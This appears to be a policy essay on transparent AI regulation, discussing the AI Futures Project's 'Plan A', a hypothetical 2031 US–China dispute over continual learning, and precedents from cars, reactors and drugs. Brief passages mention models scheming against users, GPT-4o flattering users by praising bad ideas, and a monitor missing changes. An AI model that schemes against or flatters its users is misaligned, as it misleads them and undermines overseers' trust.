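The AI Futures Project also wants outsiders to be able to judge the regulators. If an official restricts a company's model based on secret evidence and the company calls it political revenge, neither voters nor judges can tell whether the official was punishing an enemy or responding to a real danger. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that the US government can already block a model with export controls, without the public seeing how it decided or whether competitors' models were any safer. June's order against Anthropic fits this description well.

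American courts have used a public record to overrule a safety regulator. In 1981 the transport department scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the department had acted arbitrarily. The department had argued that drivers would disconnect the automatic belts, but had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead. The department issued a new rule in 1984.

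This works only if a court can hear the case. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary rules on judicial review, so even complete evidence might not have helped Anthropic much in June.

One of the plan's appendices suggests using courts as a "backstop" when a regulator does a bad job, which Krier mocked as a reinvention of judicial review. The idea is old, but that is an advantage because judges already know how to do it. Krier's doubts about China are more serious. The plan expects the public in both countries to see what regulators are doing and why, and Krier asks whether it was written with any awareness of how the Chinese state works. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so most of the pressure on a Chinese regulator would have to come from abroad.

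Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes something similar for the United States alone. A federal regulator would draw on independent research as well as industry practice and the government's own analysis. In an emergency, it could intervene before it had updated its standards, but a court would promptly review the intervention. The standards could never fall below a level already set. This rule would protect them from lobbying, but it would also make it difficult to drop a requirement that outside critics had shown to be useless.

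### The 2031 dispute over continual learning

The dispute over continual learning in Plan A's story tests this argument. American regulators want to ban the technique, which a Chinese company discovered, but Chinese regulators don't. It would let a model learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data, so it would weaken safety cases and be very useful to any covert project.

Independent risk assessors in the US side with the American regulators. Xi Jinping eventually agrees to a ban on condition that the US adopts one too, and the two countries' regulators work out the details.

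In this scenario, publication exposes the technique before anyone has built a product with it and brings in experts from outside China. But both sets of regulators still disagree, even though they have the same evidence. They may disagree partly about how to weigh a large economic gain against an uncertain danger, which more data won't settle. China also has an obvious stake in the technique because a Chinese company discovered it.

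According to the plan, governments would generally ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation weighted by its bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure, since countries normally sign agreements to replace raw bargaining with something more predictable, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. It also sees no reason to expect the most powerful countries to decide wisely, and finds it unclear whether the plan predicts that they will or only hopes so.

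The author doesn't think this gap is an accident. A procedure that suited either the US or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other. If other countries could vote, neither would want them to have the deciding vote.

The stakes would be unusually high because under Plan A each side could destroy the other's newest datacentres. In a later comment, the essay's author compares this with nuclear deterrence, which relies partly on radar that clearly shows an attack. Identifying a dangerous AI project would depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree. Publishing more evidence could help them agree, but it could also give a leader who wants to strike, or to ignore a danger, more analyses to choose from.

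Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had chosen well.

Their loose arrangement would probably be better than none, but the two governments could improve it with a simple advance agreement on whether a new technique is allowed while they disagree about it. In the 2031 dispute, the US would get its way if new techniques stayed banned until both governments approved them, and China would if they stayed legal until both banned them. Neither government knows today which side of the next dispute it will be on, so this should be easier to settle now than in 2031. They might also agree to suspend any disputed technique for ninety days while outsiders examine it.

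Written procedures can fail too. The World Trade Organization's highest appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A rule for settling disputes about AI would last only as long as both powers preferred it to the alternative.

### An agency with too much to read

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that regulators could keep up even with ordinary disputes. The reader imagined an Indian company whose model becomes "smoother to use" and perhaps also smarter. In this example, the responsible American agency has 200 employees, because it started small and can't easily more than double its staff in a year. Fifty of them joined because they worry that a computing cluster in the ocean is harming fish.

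Besides the complaints about the Indian company, the agency hears from academics that a European model is biased against minorities and that a Brazilian one is too persuasive. A month after rivals have copied the Indian technique, a report finds that it may make models more likely to scheme against their users. The agency takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and other business. By the time world leaders meet and reach an agreement, everyone is using the technique.

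The reader accepts that good AI assistants would help the agency but doesn't expect them to cure its dysfunction. The reader proposed dismantling the world's chip factories instead, and one of the plan's authors replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. The author didn't address the overwhelmed agency in that reply.

As a partial answer, the response to Krier describes regulators as setting "a low floor" by banning only the most obviously dangerous practices, which would leave them with far fewer cases. But the Indian dataset isn't obviously dangerous, so they would allow it. Banning only obvious dangers keeps the work manageable but won't slow algorithmic progress much, which the plan relies on regulators to do.

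Complaints can overwhelm an agency. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced millions of them, and one college student used a computer program to submit 7.7 million opposing the repeal. People can now also use chatbots to generate plausible technical objections in such numbers, which they could not do in 2017.

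If a hundred of the agency's employees reviewed complaints and each complaint took one person two days, they could handle about 12,500 a year. To make sure the student's discovery was among them, the agency could require critics to submit something it can check quickly, such as a program that reproduces the flaw inside the R&D datacentre. AI systems could run these programs and discard the ones that fail. This would disadvantage critics whose worries are real but hard to demonstrate, though they could still go to the press.

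Current American proposals have the same weakness. OpenAI suggested in June 2026 requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI couldn't block a release under this framework, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. A critic who found a flaw after the deadline would have to persuade the company to act, or wait for someone to be harmed and sue.

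DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposes using industry money to address the shortage of staff. Claims Journal (2026) describes the proposed board as a group of independent technical experts, modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency's authority. Industry funding could pay for talent and computing power that a government agency can't afford. It would also make the reviewers financially dependent on the companies, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence behind their verdicts.

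### How the UK assesses reactor designs

Nuclear power has long experience with safety cases, and the UK lets the public read and question them before regulators decide. Since 2007, a company that wants to build a new type of reactor there has been able to ask regulators to assess the design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The process is called the Generic Design Assessment:

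1. The company submits its safety case and publishes a version without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.
2. Anyone can send in comments and questions through the company's website. The company replies, and the regulators see both sides.
3. The regulators' specialists examine the full version. They publish their most serious objections, with the company's plans for resolving them.
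4. The Environment Agency, which judges matters such as radioactive waste, publishes its provisional conclusions and consults the public on them.
5. The regulators publish their reports and decide whether the design is acceptable.

The assessment has changed at least one important design, that of the EPR, the French reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point. In 2009 British regulators objected that its everyday control system and its emergency safety system were too closely connected, so a single fault might disable both. French and Finnish regulators joined them in a public statement. The designers reduced the connections and added a backup that doesn't rely on computers. A safety case for an AI model has the same weakness if its sub-claims could all fail for the same reason.

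The regulators' own specialists raised that objection. Changes to a reactor's design are much harder to trace to comments from the public. No comment has led to a rejection at the end of the process, since the regulators accepted all four designs that completed the full assessment between 2012 and 2022.

This precedent is therefore better evidence for expert reviewers with full access and the power to refuse than for public comment. Publishing the documents may still have done some good, because specialists have to explain their reasoning properly when they know others will read it. But the British system looks more like filtered transparency with unusually detailed reports than total research transparency.

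Outsiders could probably contribute more to assessing AI models than reactors. Few people can check a reactor's design, and outsiders can't run their own tests on a reactor. Thousands of researchers know how to test a language model, and under the proposal they could buy time on the real one. However, the EPR's assessment took more than five years. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then, so AI regulators would have to do something comparable in weeks, or assess a developer's methods once and then check each new model against them.

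### A diabetes drug and a public register

Medicine offers a clearer case of outsiders changing a decision. In 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit by New York's attorney general over an antidepressant, and agreed to post summaries of its clinical trials on a public website. The cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used the site to study rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug taken by millions of people. They combined the results of 42 trials, many of which had never appeared in a journal. In May 2007 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%.

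The company had already given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similar evidence in 2006, in an analysis that showed an increase of about 30%. Yet the agency did not issue its safety alert until the day Nissen and Wolski's article came out. Many doctors stopped prescribing the drug within months. The FDA added its strongest warning that November. In September 2010 it severely restricted the drug, and European regulators suspended it.

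This is close to what the AI Futures Project hopes for. Outsiders whom no official had chosen found a danger in published data, and a regulator that had been considering the question privately had to act. Doctors could respond at once, but the restrictions came more than three years after the article, which shows how long the later steps can take.

The critics may also have been wrong. Researchers at Duke University later re-examined the records of a large trial and didn't find the higher risk of heart attacks, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. Nissen and Wolski didn't have the records of individual patients, so they had worked from summaries, which were enough to raise the alarm, but researchers needed much fuller evidence to check it. If an AI company published only average test scores, critics could similarly raise concerns that outside researchers couldn't check.

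### Responses to criticism of AI companies

Clear examples of public criticism changing decisions about AI are hard to find. In 2025 and 2026, critics often found weaknesses in published safety documents, but their criticism rarely led to a visible change in decisions about a model. For example, Anthropic planned changes to a risk report after METR criticised it, but these improved the company's argument rather than its safeguards. METR also had better access than the public.

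Companies criticised for publishing nothing have responded. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. xAI published a report about six weeks later and kept the model on sale in the meantime. It may have planned to publish the report anyway, but the episode supports the idea that rivals will criticise each other when they can see what is missing.

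A leaked document had a much faster effect. In August 2025 Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal rules for Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, and two weeks after the report Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers.

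This case is strong evidence that outsiders can catch something a company's own reviewers have approved. It was also unusually easy, because anyone could understand the problem without technical knowledge, nobody needed to repeat an experiment, and Meta had no respectable argument for keeping the rules. The monitor's failure to detect split changes would get less attention.

People can sometimes spot a problem just by using the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days. It later admitted that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because test scores and user trials looked good. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that direct use may be the most important form of transparency. It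 also suggests that publishing the testers' doubts before release could have helped if people had read them in time.

Public criticism is more effective when an official can block the company's plans. Former employees, academics and charities publicly objected when OpenAI planned to free its business from its non-profit parent's control. In May 2025 the company announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both attorneys general had legal authority over the change, so OpenAI couldn't wait for the criticism to pass. The dispute was about control of the company rather than the safety of a model, and critics still disagree about how much control the non-profit kept.

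Governments have been slower to respond to criticism of their own AI decisions. The White House, for example, is still keeping its model-testing framework secret. Outsiders can object to the secrecy, but they can't tell officials which tests are too weak.
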